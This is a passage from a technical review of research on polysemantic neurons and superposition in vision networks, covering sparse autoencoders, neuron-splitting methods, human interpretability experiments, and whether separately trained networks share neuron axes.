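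In these experiments, every weight ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so each feature lay along a single neuron. This is alignment in the strictest sense, yet some neurons were polysemantic. Overlap between directions doesn't distinguish this case from superposition either. Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs point in opposite directions, and the network can still recover both, so the pair meets both conditions in the definition that Shi and colleagues use. Only comparing the number of features with the number of neurons shows that the features didn't need to share.

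A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If features sometimes appeared together, two that shared a neuron would cancel out, so training would tend to separate them. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, perhaps to zero. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed testing.

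Another weakness is that few modern networks use a penalty like this one. A later workshop paper by the same group, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism explains neurons like 4e:55, which responds positively to both cats and cars. In the toy model, training breaks up this kind of collision. For the neuron to keep representing both features, later layers would need another way to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that context could do this when two features never occur in the same setting, but their main model doesn't include context.

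Varying the width of a network would help show whether neurons mix features by chance or because there are too few neurons. If the cause is chance, mixed neurons should exist alongside unused ones, and doubling the width should only halve the number of mixed neurons. Another test would start training from weights that give each feature its own neuron. If the network kept this arrangement and performed just as well at the same width, mixing features was unnecessary.

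Lecomte and colleagues also propose repairing a mixed neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. They hope that each copy would take over one feature. Even if this worked, it would not show what caused the mixing, because adding a neuron would also relieve a shortage of neurons.

### Redundancy from dropout

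Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step. A feature that depends on one neuron disappears whenever dropout removes that neuron. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that networks spread information over several neurons, which protects it against this loss. If dropout removes a fraction $D$ of the neurons in each of $N$ layers, a network without redundancy keeps a fraction $(1-D)^N$ of its capacity to carry information. With error correction at every layer, it can keep $1-D$. For five layers and 20% dropout, these fractions are 33% and 80%.

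A network can build in redundancy without polysemantic neurons by keeping several clean copies of each feature, but mixing features can take fewer neurons. Suppose neuron 1 represents cats, neuron 2 represents cars, and neuron 3 represents their sum. If any one of the three fails, the other two are enough to recover both features. Clean copies would take four neurons for the same protection. Neuron 3 is polysemantic even though the layer has more neurons than features.

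Marshall and Kirchner trained an image network at several dropout rates. With more dropout, the variation in its activations was generally concentrated in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. But rotating the activations doesn't change how concentrated the variation is, so this result can't show whether individual neurons had become more mixed.

If dropout caused mixing through superposition, one would expect more dropout to go with more features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found the opposite in small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. The task was to decide whether the number of ones in a group of four bits was odd or even. To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations and calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that went to each learned feature. The effective number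 of features is then

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

which is 4 for four equally active features and close to 1 if one of them dominates.

Dropout reduced this number by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature takes up more neurons under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. Accuracy fell as well, so the networks may also have learned less. The experiment didn't measure how mixed the neurons were, but it suggests that dropout affects features differently than superposition does.

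Removing single neurons from a trained network could help to identify redundancy. If a neuron responds to several features because it serves as a backup, those features should remain readable from the other neurons. If the layer represents more features than it has neurons, removing one should make some features harder to read.

### Regions of activation space

All of these explanations except non-linear codes and look-up tables treat features as directions. Black and colleagues questioned whether a direction has a fixed meaning. With ReLU, each neuron is either on or off, and for each pattern of on and off neurons, the layers up to the output apply one fixed set of weights and constants. Each pattern corresponds to a flat-sided region of activation space, called a polytope. Crossing a side switches one neuron on or off, so neighbouring regions usually transform their inputs in similar ways.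 Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring regions rather than a direction.

On this account, the meaning of a direction can depend on how far along it an activation lies. Suppose an activation has strength $h$ along some direction, and two neurons in the next layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2)$. At $h = 1$ they output (1, 0), and at $h = 4$ they output (4, 2). The second neuron is active only when $h > 2$, and it may represent something different from the first. A polysemantic direction would then be one that passes through several regions, each with a single meaning.

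Black and colleagues tested this on the PyTorch version of InceptionV1. They first multiplied a layer's activation vector by different factors, which changes its length but not its direction. The predicted class changed, often to something related. For example, when they scaled up the activations for a cougar, the network labeled it a cheetah. Other changes made less sense, such as from a Shetland sheepdog to a dishrag.

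They note that a fully linear network would have kept the same prediction. However, the constants a network adds to its values can also change the prediction, even without ReLU. If an activation of strength $s$ gives two classes the scores $2s$ and $s + 3$, the network predicts the second class at $s = 1$ (4 to 2) and the first at $s = 4$ (8 to 7). Black and colleagues also acknowledge that scaling can push activations well outside the range that real pictures produce. So the experiment shows that a direction's effect isn't the same at every scale, but not that this makes neurons polysemantic.

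They also grouped activation vectors from block 4c by similarity and found that most groups had a single subject, such as a particular type of animal. These were groups of activations, not regions, and the groups they show based on the on/off patterns come from GPT-2, a language model. Superposition would also produce groups with a single subject, because pictures with the same features have similar activation vectors no matter how many features the layer represents.

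Black and colleagues next measured how densely the boundaries between regions are packed. For each pair of pictures, they counted the neurons from block 5a to the output that were on for one picture and off for the other, then divided by the distance between the activation vectors. In the trained network, the density was slightly but clearly lower for pictures of the same class than for pictures of different classes, and the gap grew towards the output. An untrained network showed no such difference, so training evidently places more boundaries between classes. But they also expect boundaries to separate overlapping features, because suppressing interference with ReLU requires them, so the result is consistent with superposition too.

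A more specific prediction, that the class should change where a scaled activation vector crosses many boundaries, was only partly right. In block 3a, the boundaries were densest about halfway between zero and the original vector. As the vector grew longer than the original, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but its class still changed many times. Black and colleagues concluded that the boundaries mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. The constants may explain some of the other changes, since they can alter the prediction even within a single region.

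A better test would vary only the strength of activation along a mixed direction, within the range that real photographs produce. Finding cats at some strengths and cars at others would support the polytope account, while superposition would be the better explanation if both appeared at every strength. Black and colleagues found evidence that some meanings hold across regions. They used a standard method to split activations into a small number of directions, most of which seemed monosemantic in both InceptionV1 and GPT-2, even though many single neurons did not. They accept that if networks represent features mainly as directions, describing them in terms of regions may add relatively little.

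## Recovering separate features from mixed neurons in vision networks

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some larger set of directions should each match a single feature better than individual neurons do. Researchers who search image networks for such directions usually find them, but have more difficulty showing that the directions are the network's own features and not a product of the search method.

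### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common search method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version:

1. An encoder computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary: $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$.
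2. A decoder adds up the directions $d_j$ at those strengths: $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{dec}$.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to reduce the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by $\lambda$, which penalizes the autoencoder for using many directions at once. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

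Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: curves in the direction (1, 0), fur in (0, 1) and wheels in (0.71, 0.71). Both neurons look mixed, because the first responds to curves and wheels and the second to fur and wheels. An autoencoder that has learned these three directions can separate the features. Its encoder takes the inner product of the activation vector with each direction, multiplies it by 3.41, subtracts 2.41 and applies ReLU.

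| Picture | Activation vector | Strengths for curves, fur, wheels |
|---|---|---|
| curve | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| fur | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 |
| wheel | (0.71, 0.71) | 0, 0, 1 |

However, a picture with both a curve and fur, each at strength 0.71, gives the same activation vector as the wheel, so the encoder outputs "wheel" in both cases. The penalty is also lower for this answer, since one direction at strength 1 adds less than two at 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The method therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

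To compare a dictionary with the neurons, researchers treat each strength $z_j$ like a neuron's activation. They can then look at the pictures that give it high values, ask people what those pictures have in common, or optimise an image to increase it.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers, with two to eight times as many directions as neurons. Gorton sampled pictures from ten levels of activation to avoid relying only on those with the highest activation.

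The autoencoder splits some neurons into more specific features. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries in the same orientation. It also split a second-layer neuron, which the Circuits researchers had been unable to classify, into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns.

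The dictionary for 3b also contained curve detectors. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded most strongly to orientations that no neuron covered. These others could be hidden features, but the sparsity penalty could also explain them. A curve whose orientation lies between those of two neurons may excite both, giving an activation vector like (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can lower its loss by adding a direction for such curves, even if the network represents orientation with only the original neurons. The new detectors therefore don't establish that InceptionV1 has more curve features than curve neurons.

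One of Gorton's examples is 3b:359, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features an autoencoder learns depend on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim to have systematically tested how common they are.

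The dictionaries were also incomplete. InceptionV1 runs filters of different sizes in parallel branches, and Gorton first trained on only one branch each of 3a and 3b, expecting features to stay within a branch. A later autoencoder trained on all of 3b showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch Gorton studied. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers as well.

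### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split mixed neurons without learning a dictionary. They assume that a neuron with two meanings receives each of them through a different circuit, a group of connected neurons in earlier layers. For each of the 100 pictures that most activate neuron $k$, they calculate how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

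$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the derivative measures how strongly a small change in $A_i$ would affect neuron $k$. Suppose neuron $k$ receives input from a fur detector with weight 2 and from a wheel detector with weight 3. A cat picture that activates only the fur detector, at strength 1, gives the contributions (2, 0). A car picture that activates only the wheel detector, also at strength 1, gives (0, 3). The researchers group the pictures by their contributions using k-means, a standard clustering method, and treat each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

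Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the penultimate layers of three ResNets. In ResNet-50, one neuron split into features for lipstick and boars, and another into features for printed letters and orcas. Measured with CLIP, the resulting groups of pictures were more distinct than those made by clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer. Activations reflect everything in a picture, including irrelevant backgrounds, while the contributions that the researchers clustered reflect only what excited the neuron. For a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons, splitting the pictures into two groups made each group much more uniform. The improvement was smaller for most of the others, and Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most neurons are fairly monosemantic.

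K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, so a split alone is not evidence that a neuron is mixed. A neuron with separate inputs can also have a single meaning. For example, some InceptionV1 neurons combine two pathways to detect dog heads facing either way, and PURE could split them even though they respond to one subject.

CLIP can also wrongly split one meaning into two. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in different groups. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage of using CLIP for evaluation.

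PURE is further limited as evidence about the superposition hypothesis because it uses information from the layer below to tell a neuron's meanings apart. The neuron's own layer may have lost that information, in which case later layers could not separate the meanings.

### Scoring directions automatically

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with other directions in the same layer. Their interpretability index for a direction is the average similarity, as measured by another image network, between the five pictures that activate it most. In an initial check, this kind of similarity predicted human choices from an earlier experiment moderately well for early layers, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore concentrated on an early layer, with 256 neurons,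 of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

K-means produced the best directions. It grouped pictures with similar activation vectors and used the center of each group as a direction. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored lower than these but higher than individual neurons. Klindt and colleagues also summed the activations of each pair of neurons in the layer. Most sums were less interpretable than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction were more interpretable than either.

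Klindt and colleagues consider this consistent with superposition. But k-means did about as well with 128 groups as with 512, so it could find cleaner directions even with half as many directions as neurons. The result therefore doesn't require more features than neurons. The comparison may also favour k-means, because pictures with similar activation vectors tend to look alike, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top pictures look alike.

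The most serious problem is that they found the same kind of gap between neurons and clusters in an untrained network, where it can't come from learned features. Training did change what the units responded to. Before training, colour was a better guide than the category label to which pictures would activate a neuron or cluster, and afterwards the reverse was true.

### Asking people instead

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments to test whether dictionary directions are easier for people to understand than neurons. They recruited 481 participants and analysed the answers of the 392 who met their criteria, which included passing attention checks.

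Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on dictionary directions. In each trial, the right side of the screen showed nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or direction, and the left side showed nine that barely activated it. Participants then decided which of two further pictures belonged with those on the right. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time. The task is easier when the pictures on the right share a more obvious pattern.

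The team tested 80 neurons from ResNet50, spread over 43 layers, and 80 from VGG16, spread over 11. They also constructed a matching direction for each neuron. To do this, they took the 300 pictures that activated the neuron most and collected the whole layer's activation vectors for those pictures in a matrix $A$. They then approximated $A$ as a product

$$A \approx Z D^\top,$$

in which neither $Z$ nor $D$ has negative entries. The ten columns of $D$ are directions, and $Z$ gives the strength of each direction in each picture. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Colin and colleagues preferred this method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to a sparse autoencoder because activations after ReLU are never negative and because the results depend less on the settings.

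In the first experiment, a participant could succeed without noticing what the pictures on the right had in common. If all the pictures on the left showed monkeys, for example, the participant could just choose the picture without a monkey. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore drew the pictures on the left from the same ImageNet categories as those on the right, or from related ones.

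| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ResNet50 | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 2: ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 8.9 |
| 3: VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 4.4 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and all three gaps are statistically significant (p < 0.001 in the first two experiments and p = 0.01 in the third). In the second experiment, participants answered wrongly 23.8% of the time with neurons and 14.9% of the time with dictionary directions, a drop of more than a third. They still did far better than chance with neurons. Colin and colleagues say that matching the categories only partly solved the problem, so some participants may still have succeeded by recognising subjects instead of patterns.

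The advantage of dictionary directions grew with depth. Accuracy on the directions rose with depth in both ResNet50 (correlation 0.35) and VGG16 (0.38). For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap widened because the directions became easier to understand, not because the neurons became harder, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that neurons become more mixed with depth. Gupta and Kumar found higher polysemanticity scores in the last block of ResNet-50 than in the one before. But they calibrate their clustering score against chance by comparing the clusters with rotated copies of themselves. Rotation preserves all distances, so this comparison can't distinguish real clusters from accidental ones.

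Colin and colleagues also measured how close each direction $d$ lies to a single neuron, using

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $p$ is the number of neurons in the layer. $H$ is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for an equal mixture of all of them. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread equally over 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread over about 86 would score 0.45.

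An earlier version of the paper concluded that ResNet50 has more superposition than VGG16. The published abstract says only that ResNet50's representations are "potentially more superposed". This caution is justified because each dictionary had only ten directions, far fewer than the layer had neurons. As with Net2Vec's combinations for "dog", a direction fitted mainly to pictures of dogs may just combine several clean neurons for parts of a dog. It would then score lower on $H$ than a single neuron.

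Participants did about equally well on ResNet50 and VGG16 with neurons, but with dictionary directions they did better on ResNet50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%).

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Another way to test a dictionary is to check whether it reveals similarities between networks that comparing their neurons misses. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, note that two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its counterpart in the other mixes that feature equally with $n-1$ others, their activations have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For three features, this is 0.58, even though both networks represent the feature.

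Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet from different random starts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each copy and compared the copies using soft matching, which pairs up units and averages their correlations. In the deep layers of both architectures, the autoencoder features matched better across copies than the neurons did. The same was true of an intermediate layer in the transformer, but in an intermediate layer of ResNet50 the neurons matched better. The researchers suggest that the features in this ResNet50 layer may already be separate enough for the autoencoder's errors to outweigh its benefits.

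They found a similar pattern in toy networks with 64 known features. The dictionaries agreed more than the neurons did in networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but less in networks with eight, perhaps because the two eight-neuron networks had learned few features in common.

They also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. The first network's dictionary generally predicted the second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting one dictionary from the other usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, which they attribute partly to the combined errors of two autoencoders.

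This is stronger evidence than tidy pictures because the autoencoders were trained separately on different networks. If their directions were arbitrary, there would be little reason for agreement to rise. However, both autoencoders were trained on responses to the same pictures and could have learned the same groupings from them. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new representations instead of recovering existing ones. Their $1/\sqrt{n}$ argument also applies whenever one network mixes its features, whether or not it has too few neurons.

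### Interpretable features from random weights

A method that recovers what a network has learned should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on trained models and on models with random weights. A separate language model then described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and tried to identify from that description where else the feature was active.

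The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. In a control that gave every word fragment a new random vector each time it appeared, scores were close to chance, so the random networks were apparently passing on structure already in the text. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific word fragments, while features in trained models became less tied to specific fragments in later layers. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained models, but the interpretability score did not reflect it.

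No study described here ran this exact test on an image network. The closest is Klindt and colleagues' comparison on an untrained network, where k-means already had an advantage over neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead, working with the language model Gemma-2-2B and keeping each dictionary direction within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so a turn of 37 degrees would still leave it far from that feature. Yet one restricted autoencoder scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the unrestricted version. In another comparison, the restricted version explained 79% of the variation in the activations and the unrestricted one 85%. Korznikov and colleagues regard this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the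 method itself.

Different autoencoders can also learn different features from the same network. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found this even when the autoencoders were trained on the same data. The features a network uses can't depend on the random start of an autoencoder trained afterwards, so either some of the learned directions are products of the method, or each run finds a different part of a much longer list of features.

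It is also unclear how to choose the best dictionary. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three image networks, using three datasets. All 27 combinations explained at least 89% of the variation in the activations. To measure interpretability, they had one model describe small patches of each image. A language model then used these descriptions to infer what a feature responds to and predict its activation on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

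This score did not correlate strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or a separate measure of how monosemantic the features were. One reason may be that verbal descriptions leave out visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. In a small study with people, the automatic scores correlated with human performance at 0.62, but this was based on only 14 pictures.

### What a cleaner dictionary proves

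Colin and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that people can understand some directions better than the neurons in the same layer. Individual neurons are therefore not always the clearest units for describing what a layer represents. This doesn't establish superposition, because features merely rotated relative to the neurons would produce the same result. The size of the dictionary doesn't establish it either, since researchers choose that size in advance and an autoencoder with spare directions may use them for common combinations of features.

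*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines a theory that classifiers learn linear mixtures of the features underlying their data with mathematical guarantees that sparse coding can separate such mixtures. But these guarantees don't mean that a particular autoencoder will recover the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activation vectors with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Another type recovered only three features, although it explained about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

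A dictionary's directions also need to be ones the network uses. Colin and colleagues measured how sensitive the network's class scores were to each direction. In ResNet50, the scores were about as sensitive to the dictionary directions as to the matching neurons, and in VGG16 they were slightly more sensitive to the dictionary directions. The directions are therefore relevant to the output, but a blend of two real features would also pass this test.

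A more demanding test would change the strength of one direction and check that later layers respond as if only that feature had changed. Directions from an untrained network or a random dictionary should do worse on this test. To demonstrate superposition, a study would then have to show that later layers can respond separately to more such directions than the layer has neurons. None of the image studies above reports such a test.

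## Whether separately trained networks share the same axes

Most tests of what a neuron represents depend on a judgement about which pictures belong together. Comparing two separately trained networks avoids that judgement. If training doesn't favour any particular axes, the two networks may still learn the same features, but their neurons should match no better than randomly rotated axes would. If the neurons match better than that, training has favoured some axes over others, whatever those axes represent.

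### Matching neurons across four AlexNets

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, each from a different random start. All four reached accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. Using ImageNet's validation pictures, the researchers correlated every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of another.

They paired the neurons in two ways. Semi-matching gives each neuron in the first network its most correlated partner in the second, even if several neurons end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching uses every neuron once and maximises the total correlation. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts. Others had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, and their share varied greatly between layers:

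| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Where the two methods disagreed, one-to-one matching was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same group of features. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

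A neuron that matches no single neuron in another network may still correspond to a small group of them. To check this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, predictions that used an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons were reasonably good. In the second layer, predictions that used an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons were almost as good as those that used all of them. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

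They concluded that the first two layers combine a local code, in which one neuron carries a feature, with a "slightly distributed" code, in which a few neurons share it. If the code were fully distributed, each prediction would have required most of the layer's neurons.

The main analysis has no rotated axes for comparison, so its correlations are hard to interpret. The fourth layer has 384 neurons, and the best match among that many candidates will correlate to some extent with almost anything, so a correlation of 0.5 might be impressive or unremarkable. It is also unclear how strongly the 92% of neurons without a good partner count against shared axes, because rotated axes might have had even fewer good partners.

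### Wider networks and shared early layers

Brown and colleagues had shown with a rotation experiment that a network can't use just any axes. They also asked whether separately trained networks would learn the same axes if they were wide enough. They reasoned that with infinitely many neurons, two random initializations would no longer differ, so the trained networks would have to share the same axes.

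Widening ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, even to 32 times the standard width, hardly improved the one-to-one match between them. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones.

If researchers reorder the neurons of one wide network to match another's and average the two sets of weights, the resulting network often still classifies well. This may be weaker evidence of convergence than it first seemed. Brown and colleagues confirmed the result, but found that extra width also helped without the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks therefore seem to tolerate averaging largely because they are robust to noise, and much less because their neurons correspond.

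Agreement rose when two networks shared their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise agreement significantly in both ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer. In ConvNeXt, sharing blocks also reduced the errors that occurred when they fed the output of one network's early layers directly into the other's later layers.

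Both architectures have shortcut connections that carry each coordinate forward from block to block, so later blocks may inherit their axes from earlier ones. But part of the rise may be automatic, because Brown and colleagues average their agreement scores over all layers, including the frozen blocks, which are identical by construction.

### How soft matching works

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams removed this restriction by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners. For networks $X$ and $Y$ with $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons, the score is

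$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of $X$ and neuron $j$ of $Y$, and $P_{ij} \ge 0$ is the weight of the link between them. The weights of each neuron in $X$ must add up to $1/N_x$, and those of each neuron in $Y$ to $1/N_y$. With equal numbers of neurons, the best plan is ordinary one-to-one matching, and $s$ is the average correlation of the pairs.

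The soft-matching distance $d$ uses the same weights, but minimises the differences between activations instead of maximising correlations:

$$d = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of neuron $i$'s activations on all the test pictures, and $y_j$ is the corresponding vector for neuron $j$. If every vector has mean zero and length one, then $d^2 = 2 - 2s$, so a higher score means a shorter distance.

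Suppose $X$ has one neuron for curves and one for fur, and $Y$ has one each for curves, fur and wheels. The three features are uncorrelated, so neurons for the same feature have a correlation of 1 and all others have a correlation of 0. Each neuron in $X$ has a weight of 1/2 to give out, and each neuron in $Y$ takes 1/3. The best plan is:

| | Curves in Y | Fur in Y | Wheels in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
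| Curves in X | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Fur in X | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The score is 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.67, because a third of the weight must go to the wheel neuron, which has no counterpart. Semi-matching from $X$ to $Y$ would leave out the wheel neuron and give a perfect score of 1. Semi-matching tends to make a large network look similar to every other network, because a large network has more candidate matches.

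If the features vary equally, rotating $X$ by 45 degrees turns its neurons into curves minus fur and curves plus fur, each scaled by 0.71. The best plan links the first to curves and the second to fur, each with a correlation of only 0.71, so the score drops from 0.67 to 0.47. The rotation leaves every distance between activation vectors unchanged, so measures that ignore rotation would give the same result before and after.

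Khosla and Williams applied this test to trained image networks. They rotated one network's layer gradually from its native axes to random ones, as Bau and colleagues had done with labelled concepts, and computed the score at each step. For ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the score was significantly higher on the native axes and fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers.

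The same pattern appeared when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The preference for certain axes is therefore not specific to one architecture or one set of labels. Still, they compared only a few networks, all trained on small photographs. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, criticise the field for examining only a handful of models with a single dataset and a single measure.

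### Above chance, but far from identical

Brown and colleagues concluded that networks do not converge on the same axes, while Khosla and Williams found evidence that they do. Both teams compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their results are compatible because they used different standards. Brown and colleagues tested whether the match between trained networks was close to perfect and whether it was better than the match between untrained networks. Khosla and Williams tested whether it was better than the match after a rotation.

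As a hypothetical example, two trained networks might have a similarity score of 0.4 on their native axes and 0.3 after a random rotation, while two untrained networks score 0.5. These scores would fit both teams' findings, because the trained networks' axes agree more than chance would predict, yet most of what a typical neuron does has no exact counterpart in the other network.

Untrained networks are also a questionable baseline. Before training, many neurons may respond to simple properties such as brightness, which would make them easy to match. Training could lower the matching score by making neurons more specialised, even if it also moved the networks towards similar axes. Rotated axes are the better baseline for testing whether axes are arbitrary, because rotation leaves everything else about the trained layer the same.

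An average can also hide large differences between neurons. An average score of 0.4 could mean that every neuron has a mediocre match, or that 40% have a perfect match and the rest have none. Li and colleagues found correlations from about 0.3 to nearly 1 in the first layer of AlexNet, which suggests something in between.

In theory, a task can force networks to share axes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider two networks whose values before ReLU are related by a linear map plus a constant in two consecutive layers. ReLU bends a layer's response wherever a neuron's value crosses zero, and a linear map cannot create or remove these bends. The bends must therefore occur at the same inputs in both networks, so the neurons that cause them must be the same except for scale.

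This argument applies only to neurons that actual inputs push across zero and whose output the next layer uses. Suppose no network of the given design can solve the task with fewer than $m$ such neurons. In a layer of $d$ neurons, the share with an exact counterpart is then at least

$$\frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task needs 60 neurons, at least 60% of the neurons in a layer of 100 must have a counterpart. In a layer of 1,000, the minimum is only 6%. The theorem therefore guarantees little for networks much wider than their task requires, which fits Brown and colleagues' finding that extra width did not bring the axes closer together. Real networks never satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, but Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. It is still hard to calculate how much agreement to expect on a task like ImageNet, because $m$, the number of neurons the task needs, is hard to know.

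### Perceptual networks and sensory cortex

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. The work appeared as a preprint in 2024 and as a full article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The team compared the axes of convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds with recordings from several brain systems, where an axis is the response of one neuron or one voxel (a small volume of tissue in a brain scan).

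They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of stimulus, though the 2025 abstract gives no effect sizes. Faces and food have no biological importance to a network, so their importance to humans can't be the only source of the axes that brains and networks share. However, each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so two people can have matching voxels without matching neurons.

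In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes that networks share are useful, which agreement between networks doesn't show. They trained 180 small networks on CIFAR-10 with an added loss term that either rewarded or penalised soft-matching similarity to one layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks that moved towards the reference classified pictures significantly more accurately than those that moved away, and the gap widened with depth.

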